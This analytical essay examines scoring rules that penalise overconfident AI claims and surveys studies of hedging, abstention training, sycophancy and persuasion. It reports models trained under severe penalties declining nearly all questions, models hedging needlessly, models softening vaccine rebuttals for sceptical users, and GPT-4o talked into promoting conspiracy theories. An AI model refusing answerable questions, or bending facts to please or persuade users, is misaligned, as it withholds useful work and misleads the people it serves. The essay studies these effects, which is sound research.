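The caveat rule is not a proper scoring rule, because less confidence always makes a verdict of negligence less likely. In a simple version, evaluators allow any report up to 0.9 and penalise the excess above it. A system whose credence is 0.97 is penalised for reporting 0.97 but not for reporting 0.9, so it has an incentive to understate its confidence. A system whose credence is 0.6 can report 0.5, 0.6 or 0.9 without penalty, so the rule gives it no reason to report its actual credence.

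No penalty that depends only on the report and the evaluators' opinions can be strictly proper. Such a penalty is the same function of the report whatever the system believes, so a report that minimises it for a system with a credence of 0.2 also minimises it for a system with a credence of 0.9. Strict propriety requires the best report to differ between the two. A score can reveal a system's credence only if it depends on something the credence helps to predict, such as the fact itself or, in some schemes, the answers of other respondents.

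Evans and colleagues intend their standard to prevent severe falsehoods, not to elicit credences, and they list calibration as a separate property for evaluators to test. A one-sided penalty is defensible as a way to prevent such falsehoods, but a system trained on the penalty alone has a reason to hedge everything.

In *Truthful AI*, "less confident" means less firm, not closer to 50%. A firm "exactly 72%" can be negligent because the figure is too low or too high. The penalty therefore applies only to excessive firmness, but it can apply to errors in probability in either direction. An evaluator could account for both firmness and probability by multiplying the penalty on the probability by a firmness score between 0 and 1, so that a tentative statement receives only a fraction of the penalty an emphatic one would. However, a system could then escape almost any penalty by sounding tentative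 enough.

### Penalising only reports outside a band

When reasonable evaluators would disagree, the penalty can be based on the whole range of their credences instead of a single evaluator's. Suppose that reasonable estimates of the chance of no job losses run from 0.3 to 0.7. A report inside that range gets no penalty, and a report outside it gets a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the nearer end. A report of 0.95 is 0.25 above the range, so its penalty is 0.0625. A flat claim that job losses are certain amounts to a report near 0, so its penalty is about 0.09. A rule with only an upper limit would not penalize that claim.

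The band penalty equals the extra Brier loss that a report would incur as judged by the reasonable evaluator closest to it, so the system gets the benefit of the doubt. Using the furthest evaluator instead would bring back the pressure to conform, because the report with the lowest penalty would then be the midpoint, 0.5.

The table compares the band with a single evaluator at 0.5 and adds a second band for a question on which all reasonable estimates are high. The single evaluator's figures leave out the constant 0.25.

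| Reported probability | Evaluator at 0.5 | Band 0.3 to 0.7 | Band 0.85 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2025 | 0.0625 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1225 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.2025 | 0.0625 | 0 |

The system with a well-founded credence of 0.9 on minimum wages is still penalized for reporting it honestly, but the penalty is 0.04 instead of the 0.16 the single evaluator would have given. Evaluators at 0.3 and 0.7 can apply the same penalty without resolving their disagreement. Squaring the distance also keeps penalties small just outside the range, which is useful when evaluators can only estimate a probability from wording. A report of 0.75, for example, receives a penalty of just 0.0025.

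In the second band, where reasonable estimates all lie between 0.85 and 0.95, a report of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.1225. Penalising underconfidence is a more important gain, because the one-sided rule never penalises hedging. The formula would also penalise false balance on whether smoking causes lung cancer, where the band is very narrow and close to 1. Evaluators can use the same formula for all these questions and set the width of each band to reflect how settled the question is.

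But a penalty on underconfidence conflicts with the protection for dissent that Evans and colleagues wanted. They would allow a system to say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it adds that most people, including almost every scientist, disagree. If everyone whom the evaluators consider reasonable puts the chance of a flat Earth below 0.05, a system that calls it likely is far outside the band, even if it reports the majority view. To protect such dissent, the evaluators could reduce the penalty for statements that are tentative or report the disagreement. But the more they reduced it, the less they would discourage needless caution, because a system could use the same wording to escape the penalty for false balance.

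The formula gives a system no incentive to report one value inside the band rather than another. A system with a credence of 0.7 can report 0.3 without penalty, although "probably no jobs lost" and "probably some jobs lost" would leave an employer or a legislator with opposite impressions. A company could have its system lean towards whichever end of the band suited it. Under the single evaluator at 0.5, either report would have been penalized by 0.04, but the penalty would have been the same for honest and dishonest systems.

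The penalty then depends heavily on where the band's edges are. If the evaluators raise the upper edge from 0.7 to 0.9, the penalty for a report of 0.95 falls from 0.0625 to 0.0025. If they set the edges at the highest and lowest credences on a panel of twenty economists, one member who claims a credence of 0.99 can remove the penalty for every confident denial of job losses. The same member, moving from 0.5 to 0.99, would raise the panel's average by less than 0.025. Dropping the most extreme answers at each end would stop a lone exaggerator, but it would also exclude a lone economist who was right. The evaluators can't use a proper scoring rule to make the panel members report honestly, because the rule would require the fact that nobody can establish.

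### When the honest answer is a range

So far the system has reported a single probability, but a careful answer about minimum wages may be a range, such as "somewhere between 30% and 70%". Saying that economists disagree often conveys much the same thing. Ranges make sense even for ordinary forecasts. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a forecaster who, with limited data and an imperfect model of the atmosphere, can only put the chance of rain between 50% and 70%. Classical proper scoring rules are designed for precise forecasts and do not account for this extra uncertainty.

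The obvious way to extend the Brier score to a range is to score both ends and take the average. For a range from 0.3 to 0.7, the two losses are 0.49 and 0.09 if the claim is true, and 0.09 and 0.49 if it is false, so the average is 0.29 either way. Reporting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 either way. A forecaster who cannot narrow the range therefore always does worse by reporting it than by reporting its midpoint.

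Scoring a range by its distance from the outcome has the opposite problem. The range from 0 to 1 always contains the outcome, so the least informative answer gets a perfect score. Evaluators could add a penalty for width, but the best width would then depend on the size of the penalty as well as on the evidence.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous formula that yields a single number can be strictly proper for forecasts given as lower and upper probabilities, so the difficulty is general. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that two views held by the philosopher Jim Joyce are incompatible. The first is that whether credences are rational depends on how close they are to the truth. The second is that a set of probability functions represents belief better than a single precise number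 does.

The theorem applies even to tomorrow's rain, where the forecaster and the evaluator will soon know the outcome, so finding the missing fact about minimum wages would not remove this obstacle. The band penalty is improper for a different reason. In that scheme, the evaluators hold the range and the system reports one number, and the penalty fails to elicit credences because it does not depend on the outcome.

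Evaluators who only want to decide what to let through can still apply a band to range answers. They might penalize whichever end of the range lies further outside the band. "Between 30% and 70%" would then receive no penalty, as intended under the caveat rule, and "between 60% and 95%" would receive a penalty of 0.0625 for its upper end. "Anywhere from 0 to 100%" would receive a penalty of 0.09, while "I don't know" would presumably receive none, although the two answers give a listener almost the same information. The evaluators would need a rule that treats such a wide range as an abstention.

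## What the rule teaches models: hedging everything

If a scoring rule penalizes only overconfidence, a system never loses points by being cautious. Developers train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. Training on this rule alone will therefore tend to produce a model that hedges on every subject, including those where the facts are well known.

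### Why caution always pays

Suppose a plain statement loses k points if the evaluators find it overconfident, and the system estimates the probability of that as u. The expected loss is then u × k. A well-hedged version of the same claim loses nothing, so it is the better choice whenever u is above zero. For a flat claim about minimum wages, u might be 0.9. For the boiling point of water, it might be 0.001, because the system could have the figure wrong or the evaluators could misread the answer. Hedging is still the better choice at 0.001, because the system gains nothing by taking the risk.

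If u is exactly zero, the plain and hedged versions score the same, so the penalty neither encourages nor discourages hedging. A model can still carry the habit over from other questions. If it has learned to begin with "It seems that" when it discusses economics, it can use the same words about chemistry without lowering its score, and adding them everywhere is easier to learn than working out which questions need them.

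Saying nothing is as safe for a model as hedging. In the forum discussion of *Truthful AI*, one commenter worried that punishing a system for saying anything outside a small set of accepted truths would teach it to stay silent, especially about its own internal states.

Evaluators can change the incentive by rewarding plain answers. If a plain answer earns b points, the system does best to give one when b exceeds u × k, that is, when u is below b/k. With b = 1 and k = 20, the threshold is 5%, so the system states the boiling point of water plainly and hedges about minimum wages. It would hedge on both if b were zero, and on neither if b were as large as k.

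### TruthfulQA's two scores

Lin, Hilton and Evans faced this problem in 2021 when they built TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model that replied "I have no comment" to every question would have had a perfect truthfulness score. They therefore also scored whether each answer was informative, and reported the share of answers that were both truthful and informative.

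The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. Another 37% avoided falsehood by telling the reader little or nothing. A human participant scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures. Changing GPT-3's prompt greatly affected how often its answers were truthful but barely affected how often they were both truthful and informative, so a developer who tracked only truthfulness could have mistaken more evasive answers for progress.

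An informativeness score is better at detecting "no comment" than needless hedges. "It seems that water boils at 100 °C at sea level" contains the information the reader wanted, so a grader would probably pass it on both truthfulness and informativeness. Evaluators who want to discourage such hedges have to assess the hedge itself.

### Whether the market would limit caveats

One reply to the worry about over-hedging is that users dislike constant caveats, so companies will limit them to keep their customers. In the terms used above, the market supplies b. A reply in *AMA on Truthful AI*, a 2021 question-and-answer thread, made the related argument that systems that constantly produce blatant falsehoods are not very useful, and that most applications benefit from a fair degree of truthfulness on uncontroversial topics. By the same reasoning, people will stop using a search assistant that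 hedges about the boiling point of water.

Competition for users would probably discourage models from abstaining, since few people would pay for a product that mostly declines to answer. It would do less to discourage short hedges. "It seems" takes almost no time to read, while a sentence explaining that most minimum-wage studies cover small increases takes several seconds. Impatient users would therefore put more pressure on companies to cut informative caveats than stock phrases. Users also need to be able to switch to a product that hedges less, and if the same rule binds every company, all of them may hedge.

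Commercial pressure could also make b too large, as DeVilling argues in *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper about reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers the second model rates highly. According to DeVilling, the people comparing answers mark down "I don't know" and favour answers that sound complete and assured, so models learn to sound knowledgeable whether or not they are.

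The paper reports no measurements of its own. A 2023 study it cites compared a chatbot's answers to patients' questions with doctors' answers. Evaluators preferred the chatbot's answers for their quality and empathy, but nobody had separately checked their accuracy. The study shows how a preference can leave out accuracy, but it doesn't show that the evaluators liked confidence. A direct test would show people the same answer with and without a hedge and record which they preferred.

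### How often current models hedge

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence from recent models in *Wrong with Confidence*. They put 142 factual questions to five models with public weights: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Each question had a complete version and one with its subject missing, so "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The prompt did not ask the models to say how sure they were. Two of the researchers graded the answers and classified the wording of each as hedged, qualified or assertive.

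The models did not hedge 75.3% of their wrong answers, with rates ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. When a question left out its subject, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to these incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed. The error rate rose from 39.1% on complete questions to 52.0% on incomplete ones, but the models hedged their wrong answers to incomplete questions only slightly more often (27.3% against 22.3%), and that difference could be due to chance.

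The models did hedge more when they were wrong, in 24.7% of wrong answers against 11.1% of right ones. Sadi and colleagues measure how useful this signal is with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less sure than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. Based on the hedging rates alone, only the wrong answer contains a hedge in about 22 of every 100 such pairs, only the right answer does in 8, and the other 70 are ties. This gives a score of about 0.57 (22 + 35 out of 100). The researchers obtained 0.56 using all three categories of wording.

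A model that hedged every answer and a model that never hedged would both score exactly 0.5. The wording of these five models is therefore not much more informative than either extreme, although they are much closer to never hedging. Training them on the caveat rule might well improve them at first.

The 75.3% figure needs some care. The "qualified" category, which counts as unhedged, includes plain statements as well as statements with words such as "likely" and "generally", which many readers would call hedges. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged caution. Half the prompts were deliberately defective, 14 of the 142 questions referred to answer options that the models never saw, and the researchers tested no proprietary models. The two raters' initial agreement on the wording was only 0.498 on the Cohen's kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.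 It rose to 1 after they reread the definitions and scored the wording again.

### Training models to abstain

Telling a model about a penalty does little to make it cautious. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 models of the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 generation, which could answer "I don't know" and were told they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models answered 1,273 medical questions at each penalty and with no stated penalty. None abstained in about 70,000 answers, although between 6% and 36% of the answers were wrong. In one transcript from a school mathematics test, DeepSeek-V3 called "I don't know" the safest reply to an ambiguous problem and then gave a wrong number. Penalties had somewhat more effect on very hard science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% at 100 points. Kalai and colleagues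 found similar overconfidence in newer models.

Training works better. Mohamadi and colleagues used the confidence-target scheme as a training reward, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on competition mathematics problems for each of five values of λ. On 2,538 further problems, with 16 attempts at each, the copies performed as follows.

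| Penalty λ | Confidence needed | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 removes almost half the errors and lowers the share of correct answers by less than one percentage point. Raising it from 5 to 10 removes another 2.5 points of errors but loses 19 points of correct answers, or nearly eight correct answers for each error avoided. The change still increases the reward, because at a penalty of 10, avoiding 2.5 points of errors makes up for losing 25 points of correct answers.

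Mohamadi and colleagues also checked how many of these abstentions were needless, by looking at how the λ = 0 copy did on the problems the others mostly declined. The λ = 1 copy declined 154 problems, and the λ = 0 copy got only 33.6% of its attempts at them right, so this mild penalty mostly removed wrong answers. The λ = 10 copy declined 878, and the λ = 0 copy got 75.2% of its attempts at those right, so the severe penalty mostly removed correct answers.

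A smaller model given harder questions learned to decline almost all of them as λ rose. Qwen3-1.7B could answer about half of a set of medical exam questions correctly. After training at λ = 1 it answered 54% of them, at λ = 2 it answered 21%, and at λ = 5 only 7%, while its accuracy on those it answered rose from 59% to 76% and then 87%. At λ = 10 it declined 99.6%. That setting requires 91% confidence, and none of the medical models reached 91% accuracy even on the questions they chose to answer, so declining nearly everything was the right policy for the reward, although it made the model useless.

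Any model answering questions about minimum wages is in a similar position. Nobody can establish that an answer is correct, so nobody can award the 1 point, and the only possible scores are 0 and −λ. All the training questions in these experiments had answer keys. A developer could keep a model answering plainly by mixing questions of that kind with contested ones, so that correct plain answers still earn points. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a copy of Qwen3-1.7B trained at λ = 10 was declining 97% of the easy puzzles about a quarter of the way into training. By the end it was declining about 10% of them, presumably because correct answers still earned points.

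The caveat rule is aimed more at cautious answers than at silence, and developers can train models to give those too. Mohamadi and colleagues trained another copy of the mathematics model to state its confidence as a number, using a reward based on the Brier score, and counted its answer only if that number reached the threshold. At λ = 10 it declined 54.7% of problems, compared with 34.4% for the copy trained directly to abstain. Many of its correct answers had a stated confidence below the 91% threshold. The test counted these as abstentions, but a user could have made use of a correct answer marked "80% sure".

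A model's explanation for abstaining may also reveal little about whether it was right to abstain. Among 44 abstentions on the logic puzzles, 59% came with an explanation about effort or time, such as "This is taking too long". The wording was much the same whether the model avoided an error or gave up on a puzzle it could have solved.

### False balance under pressure from a sceptic

Needless hedging does most damage on questions that are scientifically settled but publicly disputed, where it can turn into false balance. Models might be especially prone to this when the user signals doubt, since they tend to tell users what they want to hear. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, sometimes after a user had expressed concern, mild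 scepticism or strong scepticism. The single-exchange tests produced 135,000 answers.

On climate change, none of the models drifted towards false balance. Llama's rate of phrases asserting the consensus roughly tripled under strong scepticism, from 0.066 to 0.185 on Cheon's measure, while its hedging and false-balance phrases hardly changed. A separate AI judge comparing pairs of Llama's answers found the one given to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of cases. Qwen asserted the consensus somewhat more often but in a softer tone, and Mistral's answers barely changed. Cheon concluded from tests of the models' internal activity that Mistral largely failed to detect the user's doubt, so its steadiness may not mean it would resist pressure.

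Other results were less reassuring. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became weaker when the user was sceptical. When the user's scepticism built up over five turns, Llama became less assertive about established climate facts but rebutted myths more firmly, and Qwen softened overall. The five-turn tests used few questions, so the size of these changes is uncertain. Most of the measurements also rely on counting phrases, regardless of what each phrase applies to.

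All three models are small and well behind the current leaders, and none had been trained on the caveat rule. The single-exchange results show that a user's doubt need not produce false balance, but a penalty for sounding sure is a different kind of pressure, applied during training. A developer who adopts the rule could run Cheon's tests before and after training to see whether the model asserts consensus less often.

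### Measures to set against needless caution

This invented example shows what an overconfidence penalty misses. Three systems answer the same 100 questions, all with known answers, and each gets 80 right. They differ only in which answers they hedge.

| System | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Always hedges | 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
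| Hedges selectively | 70 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

If a system loses 1 point for each wrong answer it gives without hedging, the system that always hedges scores best because it loses no points. The selective system loses 5 points and the one that never hedges loses 20. An informativeness score would not change this order, because all three systems answer every question. Evaluators still need that score to catch a system that says "no comment" to everything.

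Penalising each needless hedge does change the order. If hedging a right answer adds c penalty points, the totals are 20 for the system that never hedges, 80c for the one that always does, and 5 + 10c for the selective one. The selective system has the lowest total for any c between 1/14 and 1.5, so evaluators don't need an exact figure. Mohamadi and colleagues likewise recommend penalising unnecessary abstention where appropriate. The band penalty also discourages needless hedges on settled questions, and has the advantage of allowing for hedges that are justified even though the answer turns out to be right.

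Evaluators can also report the accuracy of hedged and plain answers separately. The selective system is right in 70 of its 75 plain answers (93%) and 10 of its 25 hedged ones (40%), so a reader can infer that its hedged answers are less reliable. A system that hedges everything has no plain answers to compare, and one that hedged at random would be about 80% accurate in both groups. The five models that Sadi and colleagues tested were right in 60% of their unhedged answers and 36% of their hedged ones. Their unhedged answers were more reliable, but two in five were still wrong.

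A penalty for caution can wrongly lower the score of a system that asks for clarification. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, both raters initially marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the researchers had to reclassify 247 requests and refusals. A system is right to ask which chief the user means, so evaluators need a separate category for such replies.

None of these measures works directly on questions about minimum wages, because evaluators cannot tell which answers were right or which hedges were needless. Evaluators have to test the system on settled questions and assume that its habits carry over, but Cheon's results on climate and vaccines show that habits can differ even between two settled subjects. A test of boiling points and capital cities would therefore miss a model that answers trivia plainly but hedges on politically charged subjects. To catch it,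 evaluators would have to include questions such as whether vaccines cause autism, and mark down hedged answers.

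## Whether caveats protect readers

The rule lets caveated claims pass on the assumption that they mislead readers less than unqualified ones. Experiments can test that assumption. A useful caveat makes readers less willing to accept wrong answers while still accepting most of the right ones. If it lowers their trust in every answer equally, they avoid some errors but also reject some correct answers. Experimenters need to know which answers are right to distinguish these effects, so nearly all the evidence comes from questions that are easier to grade than the one about minimum wages.

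### How people take hedged AI answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States 40 AI answers each, with the model's explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have rated the right answer higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained information about reliability that the explanations did not convey.

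In a second experiment, the explanations began with some version of "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Participants' confidence in the answers fell with each step down in stated certainty, whichever model they saw. They trusted an answer more when it came with a long explanation than with a short one, and least when it came with none, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A hedge may therefore lower confidence much less when a long explanation follows it than when it appears alone.

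The experimenters had assigned the hedges without regard to how sure the model was. To estimate the effect of well-placed hedges, they later analyzed only the ratings where the hedge matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy. This was a simulation, because no participant spent a session with a system whose hedges were reliable.

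Even matched hedges did not help participants answer the exam questions themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A hedge can tell readers that an answer is doubtful, but they need other knowledge to find a better one. A reader who distrusts a hedged answer about minimum wages may fall back on a prior opinion.

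### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, compared first-person hedges with impersonal ones. They gave 404 online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. Half the answers opened with a hedge in two of these groups, using phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" for one group and "It's not clear, but it seems like" for the other.

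| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

The group that saw first-person hedges differed significantly from the group that saw none on all four measures. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, none statistically significant. An exploratory analysis suggests the gain in accuracy came from people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted too many. People without the AI did best, but only because the AI was wrong half the time.

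Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters, but the advantage of the first person is less certain than it appears in the table. The two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in their willingness to use the system. When hedged and unhedged answers are compared within each group, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect on agreement. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones. In the first-person group, the figures were 79.5% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

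One possible explanation is that "I'm not sure" made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers, while "It's not clear" seemed to apply to only one question. If so, the impersonal hedge suits the caveat rule better, since doubt about minimum wages shouldn't make a reader doubt the boiling point of water. Companies would also have a commercial reason to prefer it, because it didn't make people less willing to use the product.

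Hedges also led some people to consult other sources, as *Truthful AI* had predicted. Participants reported relying on their own internet search for 34.1% of the answers with a first-person hedge, compared with 23.0% of the unhedged answers in the same group. A search can find the correct answer to a medical question, but a search about minimum wages will mostly return the same disagreement that the caveat described.

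Hedges may protect readers less when they depend on a measure of the model's uncertainty than when they come from an experimenter. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged whether an AI partner had placed puzzle pieces correctly, in most conditions without seeing the board. They accepted 78.3% of the wrong moves when the partner's messages were generic, 57.1% when the messages described the move and 36.4% when they were hedged, which was close to the 30.1% accepted by people who could see the board. But in an exploratory group of 42 people, where messages carried a hedge only if the measure of uncertainty passed a threshold, people accepted 50.2% of the wrong moves.

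These experiments put the hedge where readers could hardly miss it. In the study by Kim and colleagues, it replaced the opening "Yes" or "No". The passing answer about minimum wages has "do not seem" in the middle of a sentence, where it is much easier to overlook. Real conversations also contain other cues, such as citations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when the sources give weak support, so a caveat followed by links might leave readers more confident than before.

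The experiments were also short. Participants answered eight medical questions or rated 40 answers, while a regular user of a chatbot might read thousands of caveats a year. *Truthful AI* says caveats could become like companies' long terms of service, which almost all customers ignore. It adds that caveats make it clearer which statements are unusually uncertain if they are used only occasionally. Researchers would have to follow the same users for months to find out whether people stop noticing caveats.

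### What readers understand by "likely"

The longest-running evidence on probability words concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its reports define "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers interpret the panel's probability words as intended. They showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the writers intended, and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the sentence.

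Only 3.1% of readers without the official definitions gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%, compared with 6.0% of readers who could click to open a table of the definitions. This test is strict, since an answer of "85% to 99%" would count as only partly consistent. But 32.3% of readers without the table and 26.9% of those with it gave a range entirely below 90%. Readers' estimates were generally too close to the middle of the scale. Readers also put the words in the wrong order surprisingly often, averaging 1.8 reversals each without the table and 1.7 with it.

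*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, a much larger study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, found the same pull towards 50%. It used 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. One group of readers had the official table, and the other saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, counts almost 11,000 valid responses and says that printing the numbers in the sentences brought readings significantly closer to the official ranges. It also reduced the spread of readings and made the terms easier to tell apart, and the pattern held in every sample. Both groups had access to the numbers, so the improvement came from putting them in the sentences.

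The finding also applies beyond climate reports. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read a hypothetical intelligence assessment based on NATO's probability words. Their readings matched the official meanings better when the assessment gave numerical ranges, whether or not it also included the words. EFSA, the European Union's food safety regulator, says in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* that the research literature uniformly criticises using words alone.

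Another remedy is to change the definitions to suit the readers. Budescu reports that ranges based on how Americans ordinarily use the four words matched about 40% of readings in British and Australian samples, compared with 26% for the official ranges. Even so, most readings fell outside the new ranges.

IPCC authors disagreed about how to respond. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote Shreekant Gupta, a coordinating lead author, who thought the panel should consider the findings carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, saw no need for change because none of the policymakers from 195 countries had seriously objected to the current terms. But the lack of objections is weak evidence that policymakers understood the terms, because someone who takes "very likely" to mean 75% has no reason to notice the mistake.

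The pull towards the middle makes readers less sure of an overstated claim, as the caveat rule intends. But a reader told that vaccines are "very unlikely" to cause autism may think there is a substantial chance that they do. Evaluators who score expressed confidence therefore need to choose between an official scale and readers' actual interpretations. The scale that Eikema and colleagues used for their AI judge puts "very likely" at 0.8 to 0.9, entirely below the IPCC's range.

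Readers' attitudes may also affect how they interpret caveats. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, average agreement with the IPCC's ranges appeared to be higher in countries that express more concern about climate change. This gives evaluators a reason to test caveats about minimum wages on people with different politics, although a correlation between countries doesn't show that concern changes how anyone interprets a word.

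Giving a probability would be harder for claims about minimum wages, because the evaluators don't agree on one. A system could still give a range, such as "economists' estimates of the chance of no job losses run from 30% to 80%". Readers would probably understand such a range better than "it seems".

### Disclaimers on health claims

American food labelling provides the closest regulatory precedent for allowing weakly supported claims with a caveat. In the 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration rejected several health claims for dietary supplements, saying they lacked significant scientific agreement. One was that omega-3 fatty acids may reduce the risk of coronary heart disease. In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the constitutional protection of free speech did not let the agency ban such claims as potentially misleading without considering whether a disclaimer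 would solve the problem. The court left open the possibility of a ban where the evidence against a claim outweighs the evidence for it.

The FDA calls the resulting statements qualified health claims. In 2003 it extended them to ordinary foods and introduced an interim ranking with four levels of evidence. Claims at the top level needed no disclaimer. Below that, the standard wording described the evidence as "not conclusive", then as "limited and not conclusive", and at the lowest level as "very limited and preliminary".

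The court had assumed that a suitable disclaimer could prevent deception. Researchers at the FDA and elsewhere later showed consumers labels with different disclaimers and asked how strong the evidence was. Consumers had difficulty distinguishing the four levels of evidence by wording alone. Letter grades conveyed the ranking better, but some people thought the grade rated the food's quality or safety.

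An AI system has more ways to explain itself than a food label, which has room for only a sentence or two and cannot answer questions. But the results are a reason not to rely on fine distinctions. If shoppers can't distinguish "limited and not conclusive" from "not conclusive", users may not notice whether a system says "it seems" or "it may be". A rule that only separates cautious statements from flat ones depends less on such distinctions. However, a claim with very little support could then carry the same caveat as one with a good deal, so evaluators would need to test whether readers can tell when there is almost no evidence.

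### Reporting both sides

Besides hedging, a system can show caution by presenting the arguments on each side. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler published experiments on whether this distorts readers' impressions of expert opinion. Participants saw how many economists on expert panels took each side of various policy questions. The economists nearly all agreed on some questions and were divided on others. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side.

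The participants who read the comments saw less difference between the questions with strong agreement and those without. They had the same numbers as the other participants, but a pair of opposing comments reduced the influence of those numbers. An answer can therefore create false balance even when it states the true balance of opinion, if the rest of it gives both sides equal space.

This is a problem for the caveat in the minimum-wage example, that "many people" disagree. Readers can't tell from it whether those people are economists or what share of them disagree. A system could truthfully say that many people disagree about whether vaccines cause autism, because millions of people do. The flat-Earth caveat in *Truthful AI* is more useful because it specifies that "almost every scientist" rejects the claim. Evaluators could require caveats about disagreement to include who disagrees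 and roughly how many, although Koehler's results suggest that even a correct count may not be enough.

### Misleading people with true statements

*Truthful AI* concedes that tentative wording may not protect some users from highly skilled deception. It suggests that the standard could require a system that contradicts the consensus, however tentatively, to say what the consensus is.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much skilled deception can achieve. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with an AI system that the researchers had instructed to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as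 false.

In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The standard version was about as effective in both directions. Participants also rated the system higher on new information and argument quality when it promoted the theory, so their impressions of the conversation did little to protect them.

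In the third experiment, with 818 participants, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 4.6 points, about a third of the earlier effect, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0 points. The share of plainly false claims in conversations that promoted a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, again according to an automated fact-check.

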